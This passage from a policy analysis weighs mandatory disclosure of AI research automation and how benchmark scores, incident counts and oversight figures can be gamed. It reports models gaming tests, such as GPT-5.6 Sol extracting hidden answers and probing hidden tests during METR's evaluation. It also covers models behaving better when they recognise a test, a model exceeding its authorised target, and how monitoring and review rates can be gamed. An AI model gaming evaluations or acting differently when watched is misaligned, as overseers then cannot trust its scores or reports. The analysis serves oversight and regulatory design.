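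*Researcher-equivalent hours* are presumably the hours a person would have needed to do the AI's work. The blueprint refers to four categories of disclosure but names only one, which covers safety, evaluation and oversight. A regulator would write the detailed measurement rules.

The oversight test covers whether people:

- can and do intervene before an AI system's output enters the wider research process;
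- face a volume and speed of output that they can properly assess;
- have the information and resources to verify that the system is safe;
- keep material control over what it decides.

The test exists because a review rate is easy to game. Someone who approves 400 outputs in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and all 400 count as examined. Such brief reviews might also let the company stop calling the work autonomous, which would improve the first measure too. The second part of the test should catch this, but only if the regulator asks how long reviewers spend on each output.

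Anthropic's figures for August suggest that the review rate could be very low. Its most-used internal platform ran about 30,000 agents at once, and an automatic monitor checked every action. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand, and passed about 50 of them to people. That implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million transcripts, of which people saw about one in every one to two million by this route. The true rate would be higher, because engineers also look at AI's work in their normal jobs. Still, a company could truthfully describe its oversight as 100% or as close to zero, depending on whether a machine counts as a reviewer, so ARI is sensible to specify a human.

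Developers would also have to report a material change in research automation within four business days. The blueprint's main text counts those days from when the developer discovers the change, but its summary table counts them from the change itself. As with incident reports, counting from discovery could give a company weeks of extra time if it doesn't look hard for changes.

The plan penalises knowingly false statements and failure to keep records, protects companies that correct their own mistakes in good faith, and rules out penalties for a truthful disclosure alone. This is close to a report-only duty, except that the findings could lead to stricter reporting or help to set the next round of safety standards. A developer's own safety framework would also have to set thresholds for automated research and specify the response to crossing them. A company near one of its thresholds would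 therefore have a reason to slightly understate the amount of autonomous work.

DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported on ARI's disclosure plan in late October. At the time, the White House's Super Intelligence Force was still shaping the government's dealings with developers. Under the plan, the government would publish combined figures for the industry, and companies would have to publish summaries only for the safety category.

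### OpenAI's call for shared measures

OpenAI, through its head of global affairs, also called in September for mandatory federal safety rules, including shared measures of progress toward recursive self-improvement (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). Lehane wants governments to agree on how to measure that progress and on when development should slow or stop, but he names no metrics.

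In its later update, OpenAI argues that labs should have to track such indicators and report them publicly, whereas under ARI's plan most of the figures would go only to the government. Publication would let outside researchers check the figures for errors and odd patterns, but investors and competitors would see the figures too.

The company that publishes its own measures and suggests shared ones also has a good chance of influencing which ones a government picks. That isn't necessarily bad, since the American nuclear industry also drafts its own indicator definitions. But the nuclear regulator has on-site inspectors who can tell when an indicator isn't working.

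## Capability and safety test scores as reported figures

AI developers already publish test scores with most new models, so a lawmaker might consider making this compulsory. A *benchmark* is a set of tasks with a scoring rule. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as repairing faulty software, and safety benchmarks measure how it behaves, such as how often it exceeds its instructions. Even an accurate capability score doesn't show how much real work the model does inside a company, so Chan and colleagues prefer metrics from company records.

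If a law required every developer to report its model's score on a named benchmark, two companies with equally good models could comply honestly and still report scores tens of points apart.

### The best of several runs

Models answer with some randomness, so the same model gets a slightly different score each time. If its scores average $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the developer reports the best of $n$ runs, the reported score is on average

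$$\mu + e_n\sigma$$

where $e_n$ depends only on the number of runs, provided the scores follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 2 points:

| Runs | Average error if the developer reports the best |
|---|---|
| 1 | none |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 50 | 4.5 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, the best score rose by only 6 points in six months, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At that rate, a three-point gain from reporting the best of ten runs would equal about three months of progress.

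A developer can also rerun a test and report the lowest score. If new duties apply at 50% and a model's true average is 52%, a single run has a 16% chance of scoring below the threshold. With ten runs, the chance that at least one does is 82%.

A law could require the average of ten runs, which would cut the standard deviation to about 0.6 points. A developer might still discard a bad batch and run another, but an auditor could find the extra runs in the developer's computing logs.

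### Private trials on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks models by having visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. On the usual scale for such rankings, a model that scores 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million contests and found that the leaderboard's operators let companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. Between January and March 2025, Google had 10 private versions on the main leaderboard, and Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, had 27. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

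"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment on how much private testing can raise a model's score on Chatbot Arena. One model, entered twice under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. The paper also simulates the gain from testing many versions but reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another.

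LMArena disputed this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. It also pointed out that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped.

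The last point is true, since each score had a margin of error of about 20 points. But a company that can publish whichever score is higher benefits from this noise.

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but not the advantage of entering whichever version voters like best. LMArena considers that advantage a good thing because a benchmark should help people find the best model. That is fair if readers want to know how much a model appeals to voters. But the Llama 4 model that Meta entered wasn't the one it had released for download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena described the entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and complained that Meta should have made this clearer.

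Developers can also train for the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena conversations in a model's training data from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that this benchmark has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters.

LMArena's September 2025 policy still allowed private trials of several versions of a model, but LMArena marked scores from before the model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. Singh and colleagues wanted it to publish every result permanently and limit how many versions could be tested at once, for example to three. Their stricter rule seems better for a score required by law, because a regulator can't correct for the selection of the best result without knowing how many attempts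 there were.

### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The score depended on the *harness*, which is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory and retry rules.

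ARC Prize, which runs the test, uses the same Standard harness for every company's models. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that OpenAI designed for Astra. These features preserve the model's private reasoning across requests and condense long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
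| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the second harness than with maximum effort in the first. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also printed, used different harnesses for the two models. It set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the Standard harness. With both models in the Standard harness, the scores were 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a large gap.

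*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) had argued in July that the Standard harness was unfair to OpenAI's models. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. Changing both settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's objection is reasonable because its customers get the better settings, but ARC Prize is also right that models are easier to compare under identical conditions.

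A regulator might need both figures, one from a common harness to compare companies and one from the best harness a capable user could build to find out whether a model could help someone do serious damage. Astra would fall on different sides of an 80% threshold in the two harnesses, so a law that set such a threshold without specifying a harness would let the developer choose whether the model crossed it.

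Harnesses also change over time. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that the organization significantly upgraded its harness for the benchmark in February 2026. A jump in scores around that date could come from the upgrade, much as redefining an A&E wait can make hospitals appear to get worse.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

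| How METR scores the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | none given |

The upper end of the middle row is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

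METR had to look at other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI shared, to conclude that Sol wasn't far ahead of other leading models. A regulator that received only "11.3 hours" or "270 hours" on a form couldn't have reached that conclusion.

The model's cheating doesn't mean OpenAI was gaming the test. METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning, which makes cheating easier to spot. A developer that knew about the cheating and reported 270 hours anyway would be gaming the test. If the developer never checked for cheating, the figure would be just as wrong, but a law against knowingly false statements probably wouldn't apply.

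### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its repair passes hidden tests. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, later had experienced engineers review 138 problems that one of its models hadn't solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests required a function with a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name would fail.

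That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that had never seen the answers might therefore have difficulty scoring far above 84%, and a score of 95% would be a reason to suspect that a model had seen them. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had identified as almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a detail from the software's later release notes.

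*Contamination* happens when a model learns test material during training. OpenAI tested one of its own models and one each from Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. This can happen without cheating, because the tasks come from public projects and many model developers train on public code.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. By then, frontier models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task would score 70%, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken ones.

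Some broken tasks can raise a score. In SWE-bench Pro, some tests covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. Human reviewers most often named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review found it in only 4.1%. The earlier audit looked only at tasks a model had trouble with, so it had little chance of finding tests that were too easy. A regulator that let developers choose which results to challenge would have the same difficulty, because a developer that wants a high score has no reason to challenge an undeserved pass.

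### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell 413 records of tests from 333 records of real use. The team included staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper reports AUROC, which here is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and one that is always right scores 1.

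The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's other tested models. These results depend on how the researchers question the models. Using the same set of questions for every model could lower a score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. A regulator that wanted to correct safety scores for evaluation awareness would therefore also need to carefully define how to measure that awareness.

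Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, and they treat the result as an upper limit on how often models would recognise one unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the study didn't test.

Other researchers look for signs that a model considers, without being prompted to, whether it is being tested. Anthropic did this with its Mythos Preview model by examining the model's internal activity as well as its written output. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results, the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Counted by conversation turn, 6.5% showed awareness only in the internal activity and 1.1% showed it in writing, so someone who read only the written output would have missed most of it.

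Different measures can also show conflicting trends. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that this later Anthropic model more often mentioned being tested than its recent predecessors did, while data from an automated testing tool showed the opposite. Anthropic thought the tool was wrong.

When Anthropic tried suppressing Claude Opus 4.6's internal signs of awareness that it was being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may therefore be somewhat less safe in real use than in tests. But Anthropic also suggests that the model may spot misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test, in which case it would do the same with real users.

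If awareness does change behaviour, a safety score can improve while the model stays the same. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations in real use, but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 80% of the tests, its reported rate is

$$0.8 \times 1\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 2.8\%$$

The reported figure for a later model that recognises 95% of tests would be about 1.5%, a fall of almost half, although users would be no safer. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, calls safety benchmark scores "optimistic upper bounds" for this reason.

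A model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen deliberately programmed its cars to do so. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning that it was being tested in 20% of cases to 80% during training. A law that punished only deliberate deception would miss this, but regulators could still require a developer that knew its safety score was inflated to disclose that.

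Safety scores already appear in advertising. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test based on the break-in at Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra may well be much better behaved, but to judge how far the 0% applies to real use, a regulator would need to know the number of runs and how often Astra recognised the test. After 100 runs with no failures, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%.

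Car regulators dealt with a similar gap by measuring fuel consumption on the road. The nearest equivalent for AI is to monitor models in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that attempts to get round safety or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs inside the company. That figure comes from real tasks but, like any count of failures, it includes only those that were detected.

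### High for customers, low for the regulator

As with figures on research automation, a developer may want to show customers a high capability score and the regulator a low one, sometimes on the same benchmark. OpenAI advertised that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which Anthropic uses to assess how well its models could attack software.

Anthropic's report on Opus 5 also combines record scores on several outside benchmarks with the conclusion that the model doesn't cross the company's thresholds for automating AI research or helping to develop novel biological and chemical weapons. Both can be true, since a model may be excellent at office work and still unable to replace a research team. Opus 5 did slightly better than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on some of the automated biology and chemistry tests, but Anthropic cited additional evidence that Mythos 5 was still stronger in this area. The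 conclusion about the thresholds therefore depended on the company's judgement, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

It doesn't follow that Anthropic tilted the result. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes a lower threshold, on help with known weapons. It applies the stricter protections anyway, against its commercial interest. But a company that wanted a low score could use a weak harness, allow little reasoning effort or report an unlucky run, and each choice might look like an ordinary technical decision.

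A developer's own advertising could limit how much it weakens its safety tests. If the developer announces a score achieved with a particular harness and level of effort, a regulator could require at least as strong a setup in the tests that decide the developer's legal duties. The developer could then weaken those tests only by also weakening the setup behind its advertised scores. This works like a paired metric, although it doesn't help with dangerous capabilities that no company would advertise.

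### Benchmarks that go out of date

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 98%, and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared it saturated. Scores on a saturated benchmark can't be used to tell which of two good models is better, because both get nearly everything right.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, finds that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Legislation moves at about the same speed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. If the act had required scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, the benchmark would have been useless before the first report was due. Tier 4 was meant to be extremely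 hard, so difficulty alone doesn't solve this problem.

A statute could let a regulator choose the benchmarks and replace them without new legislation. Changing benchmarks breaks the trend in scores, so the regulator would have to run the old and new tests together for a while to preserve it. If the same model scored 90% on the old test and 30% on the new one, the regulator could tell that the drop came from the change of test.

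### Who writes and runs the test

A regulator could name a public benchmark, write a secret one, or have an independent evaluator examine each model.

| Problem | Fixed public benchmark | Secret test held by the regulator | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best run | Easy for the developer | Regulator counts the runs | Evaluator counts the runs |
| Choosing the harness | Easy unless the law specifies it | Regulator chooses | Evaluator can try several |
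| Contamination | Likely over time | Unlikely at first | Depends on whether the tasks are new |
| Faulty tasks | Anyone can look for them | Few people can look for them | Evaluator can examine odd results |
| Test recognition | Possible | Possible | Possible, but easier to investigate |
| Going out of date | Often within two years | Regulator can add tasks | Evaluator can change methods |

It is hard to keep a test secret from the companies it covers. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer could copy the questions as they come in. The regulator could test the model on its own hardware, but it would then have to protect its copy of an extremely valuable model from thieves. Sarma and colleagues suggest new questions every month, tests that a computer generates at the moment of use, and strict controls on access. They want this work done outside the frontier laboratories.

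Keeping a test secret also makes its mistakes harder to find. OpenAI could find the faults in the SWE-bench tasks because it could read them. A secret test with as many broken tasks might determine companies' legal duties for years before anybody noticed. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting outside engineers inspect the test in confidence and by publishing questions once it had replaced them.

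Independent evaluators can handle surprises best, as METR did when it found the cheating and reported three figures instead of one. But using them is also the most expensive option, and they may disagree about the same model. An evaluator's access and right to publish matter as much as its skill. METR worked on Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to review and approve its post. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and didn't change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

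## Whether a compact set could support a binding duty on frontier developers

A regulator can ask a frontier developer for numbers or a written account of its risks, or it can send inspectors. Most people in this debate want some combination of these, but they disagree about which should come first and how much should depend on it.

### The case for standard figures

Forecasts of how fast AI could improve itself depend on data that only the companies have. In their September paper, Chan and colleagues discuss $r$, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all AI research, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, but they come from limited historical data. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times as fast after about 18 months. A better estimate requires the breakdown of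 research spending that Chan and colleagues want governments to collect, so a few reported numbers could change forecasts that a lot of AI policy depends on.

ARI argues that the opportunity to collect such figures is shrinking. As AI does more of the research, people oversee less of it, which makes a reporting system more useful but harder to set up.

Sarma and colleagues prefer several imperfect signals to one definitive metric. (Language models drafted most of their RAND review, which people directed and checked.) They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. Anthropic's own figures for August 2026 put the company far past 50% if "substantially" means that AI at least collaborates, but only about halfway to 50% if AI has to lead. A trigger like this can't work until the companies share a definition. Sarma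 and colleagues also expect each company to be reluctant to share such figures unless its rivals do, and a legal duty on all of them would largely remove that problem.

### The case for waiting

Khan (2026) goes through OpenAI's June proposal for a federal law line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for a think tank, the Institute for Security and Technology. Khan objects that the proposal relies on measurements and assessors that don't yet exist. There is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement (RSI) or loss of control, and OpenAI's plan would have a government centre develop the methods with the companies it measures. "Whoever defines the RSI benchmark defines what counts as dangerous," Khan writes, so a law can look neutral while the industry decides what it means in practice.

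Khan cites the 2022 federal law on reporting cyber incidents as an example of how long definitions take. Four years later, officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report.

Some useful figures don't require measuring self-improvement, though. The computing used by research agents and the money spent on staff are matters of bookkeeping, and a regulator could write tolerable rules for both within months. Khan's criticism applies more strongly to incident counts, and more strongly still to test scores. Khan also considers published disclosures the part of OpenAI's plan that is most ready to build, although most existing templates are for written frameworks and reports.

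Waiting for better definitions also means collecting less data. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. By then, a return that started in January 2027 with mediocre definitions would have produced six quarters of figures, while one that started a year later with better definitions would have produced two. But mediocre definitions can last for decades once companies have built systems around them.

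### Written accounts and people on site

California lets companies design their own safety practices and then has the government verify their claims. *Trust but Verify*, a guide by Scott Singer and colleagues, defends this approach partly on the grounds that AI changes too fast for anyone to know the right rules yet, and that premature rules could lock in policies that don't work. Companies also know their own systems best. A fixed set of required metrics could leave them reporting figures that no longer matter.

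Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) is draft guidance for any company that reports on its use of AI to investors or the public. Companies would choose their own metrics and leave out anything immaterial, even if a reporting standard includes it, because long disclosures can make important information hard to find. This is sensible advice for a bank with a chatbot, but it suits frontier developers less well, because the company makes the first judgement about what is material, and readers can't easily tell whether it left out a figure because it was immaterial or because it was embarrassing.

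A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, proposes something similar in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Outside evaluators would try to verify or disprove a developer's safety claims, such as the claim that its models have never tried to subvert its controls during internal use. A single counterexample would disprove that claim, and the developer couldn't make it look better by rounding or changing a denominator. But a developer can word a claim narrowly, and a set of true claims doesn't show whether AI did 10% or 40% of the research last quarter.

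The argument for placing outside evaluators inside AI companies is that tests miss some risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face happened well before outsiders usually test a model. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which no test of the model can measure. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

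Examiners still have to decide where to look. Anthropic's main internal platform seems to produce at least 50 million transcripts a week, so a team of six could read almost none of them. The team could use regularly reported figures to find what changed last quarter and look there. The American nuclear regulator combines its indicators with resident inspectors in roughly this way, and Chan and colleagues name it as a model for AI.

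### A six-item return

The quarterly return below is an invented example. Most of its items come from metrics suggested by Chan and colleagues and by ARI. The number in brackets is how many figures the company would have to file for each item.

| Item | Likely gaming | Paired metric | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by use (5) | Logging research agents as training or testing | Number of AI-made changes | Cloud invoices and power use for the total; sampled job logs for the labels |
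| Capital share (3) | Leaving out pay in shares, or adding contractors | Compute by use | Audited accounts, payroll records, claims for research tax credits |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions (2) | Padding the list with minor decisions | Compute used for training, since every large run needs a decision | Sampled memos and chat logs |
| Share of AI-made changes that a person reviewed (3) | Approving changes at a glance | Median minutes per review | Timestamps in the code archive; a second review of a sample |
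| Incidents, with time to detection (5) | Looking less hard | Number of runs searched | An independent search of the same logs; reports from victims and whistleblowers |
| One independently run capability score (2) | Handing over a weaker version of the model | Scores the company advertises | A check that staff use the same version |

Six items require 20 figures, because a percentage is hard to check without its numerator and denominator. A company that runs tens of thousands of agents can still manage to report that many.

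Some of the pairs are weak. A reviewer can leave a window open while doing something else, which adds to the recorded review time without adding scrutiny. The first two items also depend on the same internal labels, so a company that mislabels its computing may make consistent errors in both.

### Northmoor relabels its agents

Suppose a developer called Northmoor uses 100 million chip-hours in the first quarter and 120 million in the second. Most of the growth comes from AI agents doing research. The agents run on an unreleased version of Northmoor's own coding product, so someone on the finance team suggests that much of their work is really product testing.

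| Millions of chip-hours | First quarter | Second quarter, actual | Second quarter, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 40 | 45 | 45 |
| Training | 25 | 22 | 22 |
| Experiments | 20 | 18 | 18 |
| Research agents | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| Evaluation and product testing | 5 | 5 | 23 |
| Total | 100 | 120 | 120 |

The agents' share of computing has risen from 10% to 25%, but Northmoor still reports 10%. The total is correct, so checking it against electricity bills and cloud invoices does not uncover the false figure. The same item contains an obvious warning sign, because product testing has more than quadrupled while customer use has grown by an eighth.

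The count of AI-made changes is more useful. Suppose it rose from 40,000 in the first quarter to 120,000 in the second. The reported chip-hours per change would fall from 250 to 100, although the actual figure stayed at 250. Northmoor could plausibly reply that its agents had become more efficient, so the ratio proves nothing, but the drop gives a regulator good reason to ask about it. The regulator couldn't calculate this ratio if the return contained only the percentage of changes that people reviewed.

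How much the capital share helps depends on whether product testing counts as research. Suppose a chip-hour costs $2 and research staff cost $80 million a quarter. If testing counts, the share rises from 60% to 65% with or without the relabelling, which suggests more automation but doesn't reveal the relabelling. If testing doesn't count, the relabelling makes the share fall from 58% to 57% instead of rising to 64%. Northmoor may then want to claim a research tax credit on the $36 million of agent time it told the regulator was not research, and anyone who compares the two filings will see the contradiction.

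The other three items reveal little. The share of major decisions involving AI might rise from 6 of 20 to 13 of 20, but AI can influence a decision with very little computing. An incident report could expose the relabelling if, for example, an agent on a "product test" had altered the code for a training run, but there may be no such incident. The capability score measures how good the model is, not how much Northmoor uses it.

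A more patient company would defeat most of these checks. Northmoor could move 3 million chip-hours a quarter over six quarters, or use the generous label from its first return, so that no figure jumped. Detecting this would require access to the job records, but only a small sample of them. About 78% of the reported testing hours are really research, so an examiner who picked five reported testing hours at random and looked up the jobs would have an over 99.9% chance of finding at least one research job.

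Northmoor might also believe its own label, since the agents do test the product while they do the research. The rule would have to specify which purpose counts, for instance by treating a job as research if its output goes into the code or data for a future model.

### Report, inquire or restrict

How hard Northmoor tries to hide its agents will depend on what happens when their share of computing reaches, say, 20%.

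If the reported figure has no consequences and the return is confidential, Northmoor has little reason to relabel anything, but the regulator could also receive an accurate figure of 25% and do nothing about it.

If 20% triggers an inquiry, examiners come and ask for records, which ARI's plan allows when a filing warrants it. An inquiry would take some staff time and embarrass Northmoor, so the company has a reason to stay at 19%. A regulator could weaken that incentive by also opening inquiries when figures are inconsistent, as with the fall in chip-hours per change. Relabelling would then be an unreliable way to avoid the examiners.

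If 20% triggers a restriction, such as a halt to automated research, avoiding that number might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Northmoor. The company would relabel more carefully, and its lawyers would have a respectable argument that the agents really were testing a product.

False alarms matter as well. If five companies each report six main figures every quarter, a regulator gets 120 values a year. If 5% of normal values look alarming by chance, about six will be false alarms. Six unnecessary inquiries would be a nuisance, but six unnecessary halts among five companies would do serious damage and probably end the scheme.

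An inquiry may be too slow, because a quarterly figure can describe events from four months earlier. In the fast scenario that Chan and colleagues describe, a company would by then have made as much progress as it would in more than three years at today's pace. ARI's rule that companies report a material change within four business days would help. So would a monthly return of only the compute figures, which companies could largely produce automatically.

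Current proposals for halting AI work rely on evidence of danger. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, describes a draft bill from Anthropic. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to suspend a model's development, release or internal use. It would have to show an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. ARI criticised the draft for giving the government too little power. Under ARI's own plan, senior officials could halt work immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The FRONTIER Act would also let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders.

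A report that agents use 25% of a company's computing would fall far short of the standard in Anthropic's draft or ARI's plan, and it probably should. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse powers over the pace of research, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one. A formula might not prevent this, because whoever defines "research" could still favour one company. It seems more defensible for figures to trigger inquiries, and for officials to restrict a company only because of what an inquiry or an incident reveals.

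### Trade secrets and racing

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites information about compute and training as an example of what the company can't publish for commercial reasons. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues also rate the distribution of compute as highly sensitive. A rival that learned Northmoor had tripled the compute it gives to research agents would have a strong hint about what works and might do the same.

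Governments could also react to a leaked return. Chan and colleagues worry that a state might use very fast AI progress to turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and that its rivals might act first to prevent this. A leak could add to that fear. But companies already advertise how much of their research AI does, so a rival state wouldn't learn much from another percentage. Detailed figures on how companies use their computing power would reveal much more.

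For the six-item return, ARI's split between confidential filings and public safety summaries might mean publishing the incident and review figures and exempting the rest from freedom-of-information requests. With only five companies, an industry total can reveal a figure that one of them has not published. If the other four publish theirs, anyone can subtract those from the total.

Confidentiality also creates disputes over what counts as secret. Khan suggests that each company file a complete version with the regulator, so that someone can check whether the public version leaves out too much, and that the law name an official to settle disagreements. The regulator would then hold the secrets of every leading AI company in one place, which would make it an obvious target for hackers, although a filing of 20 numbers would be less valuable to them than the models or the code.

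### Five companies and changing definitions

Most statistical tests for gaming won't work on 20 returns a year from five companies, which differ so much that an unusual figure may just reflect an unusual business. A regulator would have to compare each company with its own past returns and check whether its figures are consistent with each other.

The small number of developers also makes thorough checking affordable. Khan argues that governments normally license private assessors when there are too many assessments for officials to do themselves, and that this reason hardly applies to about five developers. Government examiners could be quicker to set up and more independent than assessors paid by the companies, but hiring them would be difficult. A draft House bill implied funding of roughly $100 million a year for the government's AI testing centre, and Khan expects the main constraint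 to be the cost of experts whom the companies also want to hire. Many of these experts will have worked for those companies or hope to. ARI's plan would limit moves between government and the companies and regularly rotate examiners.

A regulator will have to revise the definitions as companies find new ways to do research. Khan points out that American agencies must publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons before they change a binding requirement. This process lets companies plan and makes it harder for any one of them to get a change made quietly, but it is slow. If a revision takes 18 months, the old rule would cover six quarters of Northmoor's product testing.

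If companies have to keep their compute job logs, they can recalculate earlier quarters under a new definition. Most records in other industries don't allow this. A hospital, for example, can't recover the time a patient reached a bed if nobody wrote it down. Northmoor could reclassify two years of jobs and refile the series, which would preserve the trend and show the regulator how much the old label had hidden.

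### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Such evaluators could look up Northmoor's jobs in an afternoon. The promises are voluntary, and the companies have had a lot of influence over the terms.

By mid-October, Anthropic had begun giving a METR team this kind of access, and METR was to publish the results of its risk assessments. The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. An open letter from a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the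 company they assess. Gujarat's factories also paid their own auditors, with poor results, though Accenture may do an excellent job.

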